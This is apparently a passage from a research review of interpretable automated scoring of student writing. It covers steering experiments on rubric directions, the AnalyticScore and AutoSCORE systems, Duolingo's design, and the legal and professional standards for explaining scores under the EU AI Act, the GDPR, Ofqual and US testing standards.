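To find the individual criteria, the researchers needed essays that differed in only one respect. They took 26 highly rated answers and had Llama 3.3 70B write several versions of each, every version damaged on a single criterion. "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" in the grammar version and "Three tuors will be given" in the spelling version. Two trained raters each read all 104 damaged versions and identified the intended criterion every time.

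Subtracting the average activations of the damaged answers from those of the originals gives a rubric direction, a set of numbers that represents, for example, the change from bad to good grammar. If two criteria have the same direction, the model does not distinguish between them. The directions were fairly distinct for emails and essays but not for short answers. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary and −0.10 between grammar and the relevance of the argument. It was 1.00 between grammar and spelling, possibly because the damage was not limited to one criterion. The misspelled version of the answer about tours, for instance, also lost some capital letters.

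The last step was steering, which means changing a network's activations and observing the effect on its output. Huang and colleagues added a rubric direction to the activations at one layer while the model read a damaged answer. They measured the change in the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the model's probability for each. For example, if a model gives 3 and 4 equal probability, its expected score is 3.5. If adding the direction raises the probability of a 4 to 70%, the expected score rises to 3.7, an effect of 0.2.

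For five of the six criteria, adding a criterion's direction raised the score of an answer that was faulty on that criterion by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points. But directions for other criteria worked almost as well. For example, adding the vocabulary direction to an answer with damaged grammar raised its score nearly as much as adding the grammar direction. Over all comparisons, the matching direction's advantage was 0.007 points, or about 2% of its effect. The spelling and punctuation direction was the strongest overall. The direction for the sixth criterion, relevance of the argument, was the most distinct but had no detectable effect on the score.

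Huang and colleagues conclude that the different directions act on one shared control in the models. Noise in the directions probably hid some of the advantage, which rose to 8% among the quarter of directions that they could measure most reliably. Removing the overlap between pairs of directions made no real difference.

Perhaps the models also learned this from people. Human raters are prone to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the marks for every criterion. A model that treats grammar and vocabulary as nearly interchangeable might be imitating that habit. The 75 answers had only overall marks from human raters, so the researchers could not check this.

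The test has another problem, which more essays would not solve. A scorer could judge grammar and vocabulary completely separately and still show no matching advantage. If it added the two judgements together, raising either by one point would raise the total by one, regardless of which the essay was weak in. An advantage should appear if the undamaged qualities are already near the top of the scale and cannot rise much further. That is plausible here, because the original answers had high marks, but the experiment does not establish it. A clearer test would ask the model for a separate grammar score and check whether the vocabulary direction changes it.

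The choice of models limits how far the results apply to a working engine. Huang and colleagues chose base models to avoid the effects of later training, but anyone who prompts a model for a score and a rationale will normally use one trained to follow instructions. Their models were also small and poor at the task. The matching advantage was still only 1.9% in the seven models that agreed best with human raters, but even these had correlations below 0.8. The researchers did not ask any model for a rationale, so the experiment casts doubt on statements such as "you lost a mark for weak grammar" but did not test any.

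Qwen3 235B, the largest model in either study, dates from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger. Outsiders cannot repeat the steering experiment on a commercial model because they have no access to its activations, but they could repeat the deletion test on any model that returns a score, and this time ask the model to explain its own score in prose.

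## Can language models work inside a scoring system that people can check?

Asking a language model to explain its own score is risky because nothing guarantees that the explanation reflects how the model produced the score. Some designers therefore use the model only to find evidence in a student's answer, then convert that evidence into a score with a short calculation that a person could repeat by hand.

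The most fully worked example is AnalyticScore, which Kim and colleagues built at Stanford University. It marks answers of one to five sentences in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 receives up to 1,000 students' answers to a question and lists 15 short statements that many of them make and that help to tell the answers apart. Each statement expresses a single idea, which may be right or wrong.
2. A language model compares a new answer with each statement and labels the statement as present, partly present or absent.
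3. An ordinal regression, which is a regression for ranked categories such as marks, adds up a weight for each label and compares the total with a set of thresholds.

Human marks come in only at the third step, where the regression learns its weights and thresholds from them.

One of the questions asks how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. Here is an invented example with three statements instead of 15:

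| Statement | Label | Weight added |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas and koalas are specialists | Present | 0.9 |
| Pandas eat almost nothing but bamboo | Present | 0.6 |
| Pythons can live in many habitats | Absent | 0 |

The total is 1.5. If a score of 1 requires a total of at least 1.0 and a score of 2 requires at least 2.0, the student gets a 1. A marker then notices that the student also wrote "pythons can survive nearly anywhere", which the language model missed. The marker changes the third label to "present", which adds 0.6, raising the total to 2.1 and the score to 2. The marker can be sure of the new score because they have redone the calculation that produced the old one.

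The real system has a separate weight for each of the three labels, which makes 45 weights per question. The published formula does not require a full match to earn more than a partial one. Weight could also be split almost arbitrarily between statements that usually occur together, as it was between words per second and syllables per second in the speech example. To get sensible weights, a developer might have to add the constraints that Loukina and colleagues used.

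Labelling takes up most of the computing. The language model writes reasoning before each label, but the program discards it so that nobody can mistake it for an explanation. The program repeats the request until one label has come up three times, which takes between three and seven attempts. Labelling one answer against fifteen statements therefore takes at least 45 requests. To reduce the computing, Kim and colleagues also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate the labels that OpenAI's o4-mini gave to a sample of 10,000 answer-statement pairs.

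### Four principles

AnalyticScore follows four principles that Kim and colleagues propose for any interpretable scoring system. Explanations should be *faithful* to the calculation that produced the score. Features should be *grounded*, so that each one stands for something a person can find in the student's work or the task. The scoring should be *traceable*, which means it consists of separate, well-defined steps. The steps should be *interchangeable* with human work, so that a person could carry out any of them and substitute their own result.

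These principles rule out most methods that other researchers have offered as explanations. A language model's rationale does not meet the faithfulness principle. Feature importance values and highlighted words don't give a person any steps to redo. Kim and colleagues also object to the similarity scores that neural additive models use, because a similarity of 0.83 has no clear meaning in words, unlike "partly present."

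The four principles apply to how a system reaches a score, so a system could satisfy them all and still reward the wrong things. Kim and colleagues did not test whether their 15 statements matched what each question was meant to measure, because they had no access to the test designers' decisions. But a science teacher could read the list in a few minutes and object to a statement, which is much easier than finding what to object to in a neural network.

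### The cost in accuracy

Kim and colleagues tested AnalyticScore on the ten school questions that Hardy, one of the co-authors, used for the meta-analysis of language models' marking. These are the average QWK figures:

| | Science (5 questions) | Informational reading (3) | Literature (2) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Best opaque model in each column | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
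| AnalyticScore, labels from GPT-4.1 mini | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| AnalyticScore, labels from the trained Llama | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted for a score | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The best opaque model overall was another version of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on human marks with the rubric in its input. AnalyticScore's average was 0.06 lower, a larger drop than that of ETS's short lasso on spoken English. However, the lasso selected from ready-made features, while AnalyticScore started with only the students' answers.

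AnalyticScore outperformed prompted GPT-4.1 on eight of the ten questions. It had an advantage in this comparison because its regression learned from more than 1,000 human-marked answers to each question, while GPT-4.1 received the rubric and ten examples of each score. Some of the improvement probably comes from fitting the human marks rather than from splitting the task into steps. Still, for a developer who has those marks, the readable system performs at least as well on average as a prompted one.

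AnalyticScore trailed the best opaque model most on literature, by 0.09, though with only two questions this could easily be chance. On one of them, the question about Rose, it used 30 statements, 15 for the character trait and 15 for the supporting detail, and reached 0.61, compared with 0.96 for human markers. A plausible reason for the wider gap on literature is that its formula can give credit for a trait and for a detail but cannot check that the detail supports the trait, since each statement adds its weight regardless of the others.

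The same difficulty arises with other rubrics that require a combination of ideas. A student who gives two good similarities between pandas and koalas, but no difference between those animals and pythons, could pass a threshold intended for students who give one of each. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that simple addition may miss the logic of complex questions and suggest replacing it with a chain of small steps whose results people can inspect. Some of those steps might be language models too, so a developer would have to make sure people could still check each one.

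### Do people agree with the labels?

AnalyticScore's explanation of a score depends entirely on its labels. The researchers checked the models' labels against those of the seven annotators, including two of the paper's authors. The annotators judged 50 answer-statement pairs in each subject area, and the majority vote became the human label for each pair.

The annotators agreed only moderately, even on a task as narrow as finding a paraphrase. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.72 for science, 0.70 for informational reading and 0.68 for literature, just above the usual minimum of 0.667.

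The trained Llama's labels agreed with the human labels with a QWK of 0.90 for science, 0.72 for informational reading and 0.81 for literature. The literature figure is suspiciously high, because Llama learned to label from o4-mini, which reached only about 0.50 on literature. GPT-4.1 mini reached about 0.53. A model seldom outperforms the model it learned from by that much, so the difference is probably due in large part to the small sample. The paper gives ranges only 0.01 or 0.02 wide for these figures, but 50 pairs are too few to justify such narrow ranges.

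The models were weak at identifying partial matches. Kim and colleagues measured agreement on each label with F1, which combines the share of true cases a model found with the share of its claims that were right, and has a maximum of 1. For "absent", all the models scored 0.87 or higher. For "partly present", they ranged from about 0.11 to 0.70, and the trained Llama never scored above 0.26. In science, the human annotators would have called about 4% of all pairs partial, while GPT-4.1 mini gave that label to 13%.

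Overall agreement is high despite this problem because most statements are absent from most answers, and absence is easy to recognise. The borderline cases matter most to a student who appeals. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the vague definition of a partial match and the rarity of partial matches in the human labels. Developers could try dropping the partial-match category, which would make the labels easier to check but might make the scores less accurate.

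### Has the black box only moved?

A sceptic could say that AnalyticScore only moves the opacity from the score to the labels. GPT-4.1 mini's decision that a statement is absent from an answer is as opaque as its decision to give the answer a 1 would be.

A reader can check a label against the student's answer without knowing how the model arrived at it. If the student wrote "pythons can survive nearly anywhere", anyone can see that the label "absent" is wrong. A reader can check a score of 1 only by marking the answer again. The labels replace that one large judgement with 15 small ones, each with evidence that two people can look at together.

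This reply works well for a single disputed answer but less well for a large testing programme. If an explanation has 15 labels, each with a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 15 are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. More than half of all explanations would then contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes would not change the score, but those that did would remain unless somebody checked the labels.

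People can correct labels only for statements on the list, and GPT-4.1 picks statements that many students make. If a student gives a correct but unusual reason, all 15 labels may rightly be "absent", and the student gets a low score even though the explanation of that score contains no errors. A marker would notice the problem by reading the answer, but not by checking only the labels. Test developers could add rare but correct ideas to the list by hand, but a regression can hardly learn a weight for a statement that almost no students made.

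The labelling instructions could also disadvantage students who write less fluently. A statement counts as present only if the answer paraphrases it directly in clearly synonymous wording, and is labelled "absent" if the answer merely implies it. This makes the labels easier to check, but a student who understands the point and expresses it clumsily might lose credit that a generous teacher would give. Feser and Tschisgale found that language models undermarked such answers in physics.

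### When the label is a judgement of quality

*Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features* (Bruno and Becker, 2025) relies on judgements such as whether a story deserves 3 out of 4 for narrative technique, which are harder for readers to check than whether an answer mentions bamboo. Bruno and Becker work for the testing company Pearson and used six eighth-grade story-writing tasks from American state tests.

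They took five elements of story writing from the Common Core, a set of American school standards, and had Claude Haiku 3.5 write a rubric for each. After checking the rubrics by hand, they asked three language models to rate every story from 0 to 4 on each element. A regression then predicted the human mark from the five ratings. It allowed no negative weights, and it included a penalty that reduces the effects of overlap between ratings. These are the average weights across the six tasks, with the average QWK on test essays in the last row:

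| | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, characters and sequence of events | 24% | 13% | 19% |
| Narrative techniques, such as dialogue and pacing | 34% | 30% | 17% |
| Transitions | 17% | 30% | 16% |
| Precise and descriptive language | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| Conclusion | 16% | 13% | 1% |
| Agreement with human marks (QWK) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Bruno and Becker see the readable weights as the main benefit. With Gemma's ratings, almost half of the mark depended on descriptive language and almost none on the conclusion. A writing teacher could recognise that as a warning without knowing any machine learning. The example is persuasive, but Gemma's poor agreement with human marks was already enough reason to reject it. The weights would be more valuable if they exposed a fault in a model that agreed well with people, as e-rater's weights did when the committees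 read them.

The two better models also led to different estimates of what the human markers valued. Transitions counted for 17% of the mark with GPT-4o mini's ratings and 30% with Llama's, although the markers and tasks were the same. The weights partly reflect how well each language model rates transitions, so a parent would be wrong to read "transitions make up 30% of the mark" as a fact about good stories.

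Pearson's existing engines for the same tasks had an average QWK of about 0.91, roughly 0.10 higher than the readable version. Bruno and Becker chose their essays so that each score was about equally common where possible, and spreading out the scores tends to raise QWK. If the figures for the existing engines come from an ordinary mix of essays, the real gap is probably larger.

The objection about labels is stronger here, because Bruno and Becker had no human ratings of the five elements and so cannot say whether a 3 for narrative technique was right. They report that an earlier study by their group found only low to modest agreement between language models and people on such ratings. *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability* (2025) calls the older features of scoring engines, such as counts of word sequences, proxies that need further work before they explain anything. Until someone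 compares it with human ratings, a rating called "narrative technique" may also be a proxy, even though it sounds more meaningful than a count.

The five ratings may not be separate judgements. Huang and colleagues found that small language models' internal directions for grammar and vocabulary had nearly interchangeable effects on the score. If a model's ratings for traits such as transitions and conclusions mostly reflect one overall judgement of a story, the regression will still give each rating its own weight, and the explanation will present that judgement as five separate ones.

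### When a language model still decides the score

A scoring system can produce a readable record of the evidence even if people can't follow how it calculates the score. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models in sequence. The first fills in a structured record based on the rubric. For one science question, it records whether the student drew a valid conclusion and lists any improvements the student suggested to the experiment. The second model receives this record, the rubric and the original answer, and assigns the score.

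The record looks like AnalyticScore's labels, but the second model also receives the original answer, so it can ignore or contradict the record. Wang and colleagues intend this, because it lets the second model correct the first model's mistakes. However, a teacher who finds an error in the record can't tell whether it affected the score. Altering the record while leaving the answer unchanged would show how much the record affects the score, but the researchers do not report such a test.

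For that science question, the second model may be unnecessary. The rubric gives 3 points for a valid conclusion with two improvements, 2 points for a conclusion with one improvement or for two improvements alone, and 1 point for a single element. The score is therefore:

score = 1 if the conclusion is valid, otherwise 0, plus the number of improvements, up to 2

A program could apply this rule to the record, much as Li and colleagues used a program to turn GPT-4's yes-or-no checks into marks. Wang and colleagues do not compare their second model with such a rule, so their results cannot show whether giving the decision to a language model improved the scores.

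They compared AutoSCORE with asking the same model for a score directly. The table gives QWK without and then with the extra step:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.26 |
| Biology | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
| English | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.35 → 0.45 |
| Essays | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.19 |

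Agreement rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, most reliably in English and on the essays, where the rubrics have several parts. Wang and colleagues overstate the improvement by calling it consistent. They also write that GPT-4o's exact matches on the essays rose by 26.9%, but their table shows a fall from 28.0% to 26.9%. Many of the improved figures are still too low for real use. Even the best essay result, 0.58, is well below the common threshold of 0.70.

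The record was fairly accurate. Two trained annotators independently checked a fifth of the science and biology answers and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's judgment of whether the conclusion was valid matched theirs on 90% of the science answers, but its count of improvements to the design matched on only 72%. An error in that count could lower a student's score by a point under the simple rule, but its effect under AutoSCORE is unknown.

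### Limiting a language model to one part of the score

The Duolingo English Test, an online test that universities use for admissions, already uses language models to score candidates. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) states that AI scores every answer. Supervisors check for problems such as answers that make no real attempt at the task, but do not give marks.

The Duolingo English Test's designers divide the construct into parts and compute separate features for each one. Writing has four parts (content, discourse coherence, vocabulary and grammar), and speaking adds fluency and pronunciation. According to Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025), one grammar feature is the average depth of the diagrams of each sentence's structure, and one fluency feature is the number of words per second. For coherence, a language model fine-tuned on experts' ratings rates the answer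 from 0 to 6.

That rating can affect the score only through coherence. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 report that explains why, *Scoring Writing & Speaking on the Duolingo English Test*, by Nitin Madnani, Phoebe Mulcaire and Danwei Cai. Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai write that scoring an answer directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". Madnani had earlier helped develop RSMTool at ETS, and Duolingo's design follows the same tradition of computing named features and then combining them. Because each part enters the formula separately, Duolingo can measure how much it contributed to a score.

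The restriction limits the damage from a bad rating. Suppose coherence counts for a quarter of the writing mark and every part uses the same scale from 0 to 6. If the language model rates an answer's coherence two points too high, the mark rises by half a point, instead of the two points it would rise if the model had given the whole mark.

The restriction doesn't make the rating itself easier to understand. A candidate can't point to a single sentence to prove that coherence deserved a 5 instead of a 4, as they could to prove a label wrong in AnalyticScore. Grammatical errors might also affect the language model's coherence rating, in which case they would count twice, once in each part. Huang and colleagues' results make this worth testing, although they studied small models without fine-tuning.

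Some of the other features share weaknesses with older engines. The manual's example of a content feature is the similarity between the question and the answer, measured by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the two texts. Kim and colleagues would not call this feature grounded, and an answer that repeats the question might score well on it, as copied essays could on e-rater's vocabulary measure. Duolingo does check for off-topic and heavily repetitive answers and gives them very low scores.

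Duolingo says on its website that its models "aren't generic 'black boxes'" because they are built around specific language skills. It adds that a machine learning model, trained to reproduce human scoring, combines the features. The company can presumably inspect that step, but its public explanation gives no weights, so a candidate could not repeat the calculation. Candidates receive a score for writing but none for coherence. The control and verifiability that Madnani and colleagues discuss are therefore available mainly to Duolingo, and outsiders must rely on its account of how the parts contribute.

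Duolingo also infers too much from the agreement between its automated scores and human ratings. In its manual, the automated scores correlate with average human ratings at 0.84 for speaking and 0.85 for writing, while two humans' ratings of single answers correlate at 0.85 and 0.87. Duolingo takes this similarity as a sign that its automated scorers measure the same parts of the construct as human raters and give them the same weight. But the old experiments with word counts had already shown that close agreement does not prove this, and average ratings are easier to match than single ones.

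The 2026 guide tells teachers that the AI agreed with humans "about 85% of the time". That figure appears to come from the correlations in the manual. If so, it is a mistake to present it as a rate of agreement. Two sets of marks can correlate at 0.85 but seldom be identical, for example if one marker is consistently about a point stricter than the other.

Duolingo's Interactive Speaking task comes closer to AnalyticScore. Candidates answer a series of spoken questions, each with its own list of key points. The system measures how fully a candidate completed the task by counting how many of those points the answers covered. If Duolingo provided these lists with the scores, candidates could compare the lists with a transcript of their answers and point to anything the system had missed.

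## What explanation do laws and testing standards require?

Duolingo chooses how much of its scoring method to explain to candidates. Whether a testing body must explain more depends mostly on where it operates and whether a person helped mark the test. European Union law gives people some rights to an explanation, but its rules for high-risk AI do not fully apply yet. England's exam regulator requires human judgement rather than specifying what the owner of a scoring engine must explain. Under US professional standards, developers should justify their scoring methods to specialists but need not explain individual marks to students.

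### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, which include evaluating what students have learned. The European Commission's web page *Education and vocational training* gives as reasons that such systems can affect a person's education, career and ability to earn a living, and that badly designed ones can perpetuate discrimination.

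The classification depends on what the mark is used for, not on how easy the model is to interpret. An essay-grading system is high-risk if its grades count towards a final evaluation, even if it only proposes them to a teacher. An app that corrects a learner's pronunciation is not high-risk if no teacher uses the results for grading. A tool that looks for odd patterns in teachers' grading is exempt if people investigate what it flags. The classification is less clear for an engine that marks every essay to check a human marker, as e-rater does on the American graduate admission test. The engine doesn't set the final mark, but it evaluates the student's work, and its mark can trigger a second reading.

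The European Commission has not settled these boundaries. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). The final version will not be binding either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

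The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output, and must supply instructions covering its accuracy and limitations. The design must also let human overseers understand those limitations, avoid relying on the system too readily, and override it. The deployer must appoint competent overseers and tell students that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. None of these duties expressly requires a model whose calculation a person can follow. Nobody has yet tested how opaque a model can be before a deployer can no longer "interpret" its output.

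Article 86 gives students themselves the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the student believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, which include education.

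This wording may leave a gap for admission tests, because the university that rejects an applicant over a test score is not the company that ran the scoring engine. The company could argue that it didn't make the decision, and the university could argue that it didn't deploy the engine.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for exam marking and the other uses on the same list, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

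An engine already on the market by December 2027 is exempt from the Act's duties until its design changes significantly. If the developer intends it for public authorities, the developer and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers often refit their engines on new human marks, as Cambium did in Texas during the testing period. It is unclear whether refitting counts as a significant design change, and a company with an old engine has a reason to argue that it does not.

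The start date of the right to an explanation is also uncertain. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation does not explicitly postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that class systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A testing body could argue that nobody can use the right before then, and the exemption for older engines strengthens that argument. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

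### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the amended AI Act does not change it. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam, the Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. Candidates can therefore generally ask for a copy of both. If a testing body stores a language model's rationale for a score with the candidate's answer, the same reasoning would probably entitle the candidate to see the rationale, even if it does not reflect how the model produced the score.

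Candidates have stronger rights if a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids such decisions unless a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 also entitles candidates to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

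Two rulings on credit scores suggest how these rights might apply to exam scores. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By analogy, a testing company could not avoid its duties just because a university made the final choice. That would close the gap in the AI Act for tests that no person marks.

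The other ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after failing an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh its interests against the customer's. No ruling has yet applied this test to an essay score. If it does apply, an explanation must be both understandable and faithful to the scoring procedure actually used, so a plausible account of a different procedure would not be enough.

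These stronger rights do not normally apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act would still cover many such cases, since it applies even if the AI only assisted. But the law firm Steptoe notes that it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. It could have more effect in exam marking, because many testing programmes combine human and machine marks.

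### England's insistence on human judgement

Ofqual regulates the boards that award school qualifications in England, including GCSEs and A levels. It published its policy on AI in April 2024 and revised it in July 2026 (Ofqual, 2024). Williamson (2026) writes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, an Ofqual working paper, that as of 14 January 2026 a board would break Ofqual's rules if it used AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark. At one point Williamson extends this to AI as the "sole or primary marker". The rules require human judgement in marking, and Ofqual is also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and opacity. The working paper is a contribution to discussion and does not create rules.

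Williamson nonetheless considers what an exam board would have to prove about AI marking if Ofqual allowed it. Under H5.2, one of Ofqual's existing conditions, the board would have to show that a mark took account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer. This would be difficult with an opaque model because, without further tests, nobody could know whether it had marked only the first half of the answer. That is a realistic worry, since BERT has a length limit and SkipFlow gave little credit to later words.

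The older feature-based engines are the only trained engines in Williamson's comparison that count as fully interpretable, and only experts can interpret them. Williamson also doubts that attribution methods and language models' stated reasons reliably reflect how a score was produced, so a board could not make an opaque engine acceptable merely by attaching an explanation to each mark.

It also could not do so merely by adding a person. Williamson cites legal researchers who argue that the machine still makes the decision if a person approves its output without challenging it. People who see the machine's mark first may also anchor on it, as the informed committee may have anchored on e-rater's weights. Williamson finds it more promising to have the person and the machine mark separately and to review the answers where their marks differ. This saves no marking time, but Ofqual particularly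 supports work on using AI to check quality.

A board would also need explanations to correct its marking mistakes. If it finds a wrong mark but not the cause, it may have to ask people to re-mark every answer. Knowing the cause would let it re-mark only the affected answers, although some students would then have human marks and others machine marks.

Williamson describes Jocelyn Maclure's reply to the objection that human markers are opaque too. Maclure thinks the objection wrongly compares AI with individual minds instead of institutions. One judge may be biased, but courts have procedures to limit the damage. Exam boards likewise train their markers and monitor their work. This explains well why people trust human marking, but a board could apply some of the same checks to a scoring engine.

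### Professional standards in the United States

American testing programmes commonly follow the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations published in 2014. Under Standard 4.19, which covers the automated scoring of complex answers, developers should document the characteristics of answers at each score level and the theoretical and empirical grounds for using the algorithm. The commentary acknowledges that companies rarely publish their scoring rules and weights, and that publishing them could help coaches raise scores without improving students' skills. When the rules are not published, a general description is acceptable, and independent experts may review the algorithm in confidence.

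The BABEL essays give some support to the worry about coaching. But under this arrangement, an engine could meet the standard even if none of the students whose essays it marked could see its weights.

ETS wrote more detailed guidance for its own staff and hoped other organisations would adopt it. In *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) ask developers to provide evidence for each intended use of a score and to check that the scoring doesn't disadvantage any group. They set no universal threshold for agreement with human markers, and they say, in a passage that Williamson quotes, that the evidence "should include more" than agreement.

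Williamson also discusses a proposal by Ferrara and Qunbar to relax the usual demands by accepting scores from a partly opaque engine if it is at least as accurate as human markers and "significant portions" of its features are explainable and relevant to the construct. Williamson suggests defining a significant portion by how much of the variation in scores the explainable, relevant features account for. Overlap between features would make that figure hard to trust, as it did with e-rater's weights.

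Neither the *Standards* nor the ETS guidance is law, though ETS recommends writing its practices into agreements with clients where possible. The nearest federal rules are the regulations under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, which let parents, and students from the age of 18, inspect education records. They also require schools and state education agencies to respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret those records. A parent could argue that this requirement covers a machine-generated essay score, but the argument is untested. Courts have generally let families use the Act to challenge whether a school recorded a grade correctly, not whether the student deserved it.

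State laws on automated decisions may go further. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required companies that used AI in an adverse decision, including one about access to education, to state the principal reasons and offer an appeal. Legislators postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect, so its original wording may not describe what a student in Colorado can demand now.

### A student contests an essay mark

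Suppose a machine, with no human rater, gives an essay 3 out of 6, and the student needs a 4. The student suspects that the machine missed the conclusion.

With a weighted feature model, the testing body could show how it calculated a score. Suppose an average essay gets 3.5, and a student's essay loses 0.6 for organisation and 0.1 for grammar and gains 0.2 for vocabulary, which makes 3.0. If the testing body also lists the parts of the essay that the program found, the student can see that it missed the conclusion. If counting the conclusion brings organisation up to average, the total becomes 3.6, which rounds to 4. The student has then proved that the program made a mistake and that the essay got a 3 instead of a 4 because of it.

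An attribution chart for a neural network might start from the same 3.5, subtract 0.4 for length and 0.2 for repeated verbs, and add 0.1 for everything else. The student could not tell from this chart whether the network had missed the conclusion. The testing body could check by deleting the conclusion and rescoring the essay. If the score stayed at 3.0, the conclusion had not affected it.

A language model's rationale for a score might include the false statement that the essay "lacks a conclusion". The student could quickly disprove this by pointing to the last paragraph, but could not show that the error had lowered the score.

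A list of checked statements might include "the writer sums up the argument at the end", with the label "absent" and a weight. A student who had written such a summary could point to it, and anybody could then correct the label and recalculate the score. This example is hypothetical because AnalyticScore marks answers of one to five sentences, not essays. An essay would also need statements that are harder to check, such as "the evidence supports the main claim".

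The table estimates whether each explanation would satisfy the rules. No court has tested either of the EU columns on an essay score.

| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, if no person took part | Ofqual's condition H5.2 | 2014 *Standards* and ETS guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, feature values and parts found | Probably, in plain language | Probably, in plain language | Not alone | Not alone, but strong evidence |
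| Attribution chart | Uncertain | Only if faithful and understandable | Not alone | Not alone |
| Language model's rationale | Possibly | Not without proof that it is faithful | No | No |
| Checked statements | Probably | Probably | Not alone | Not alone, but strong evidence |

The rationale is most likely to be sufficient under Article 86, which requires the "main elements" of the decision and does not mention the model's calculation. A testing body could argue that "the system marked your essay and found no conclusion" is enough. The student could reply that the missing conclusion is not a main element if it did not affect the score. The testing body would then need evidence that it did, such as the system's score for a version of the essay with a conclusion added.

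Under Ofqual's condition, a readable explanation could count against the board by showing that the mark had ignored admissible evidence. For example, E-rater's measure of organisation gave no credit for a fourth main idea, and a checklist gives none for a correct point missing from the list. Under the rules in force in January 2026, none of the four explanations could have made this mark acceptable in England, because no person had judged the essay.

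The American documents concern the scoring method as a whole, so an explanation of one essay could not satisfy them. A developer would have to show that the features or statements suit the construct across many essays and groups of students. Neither document would require the developer to explain an individual student's score to that student.
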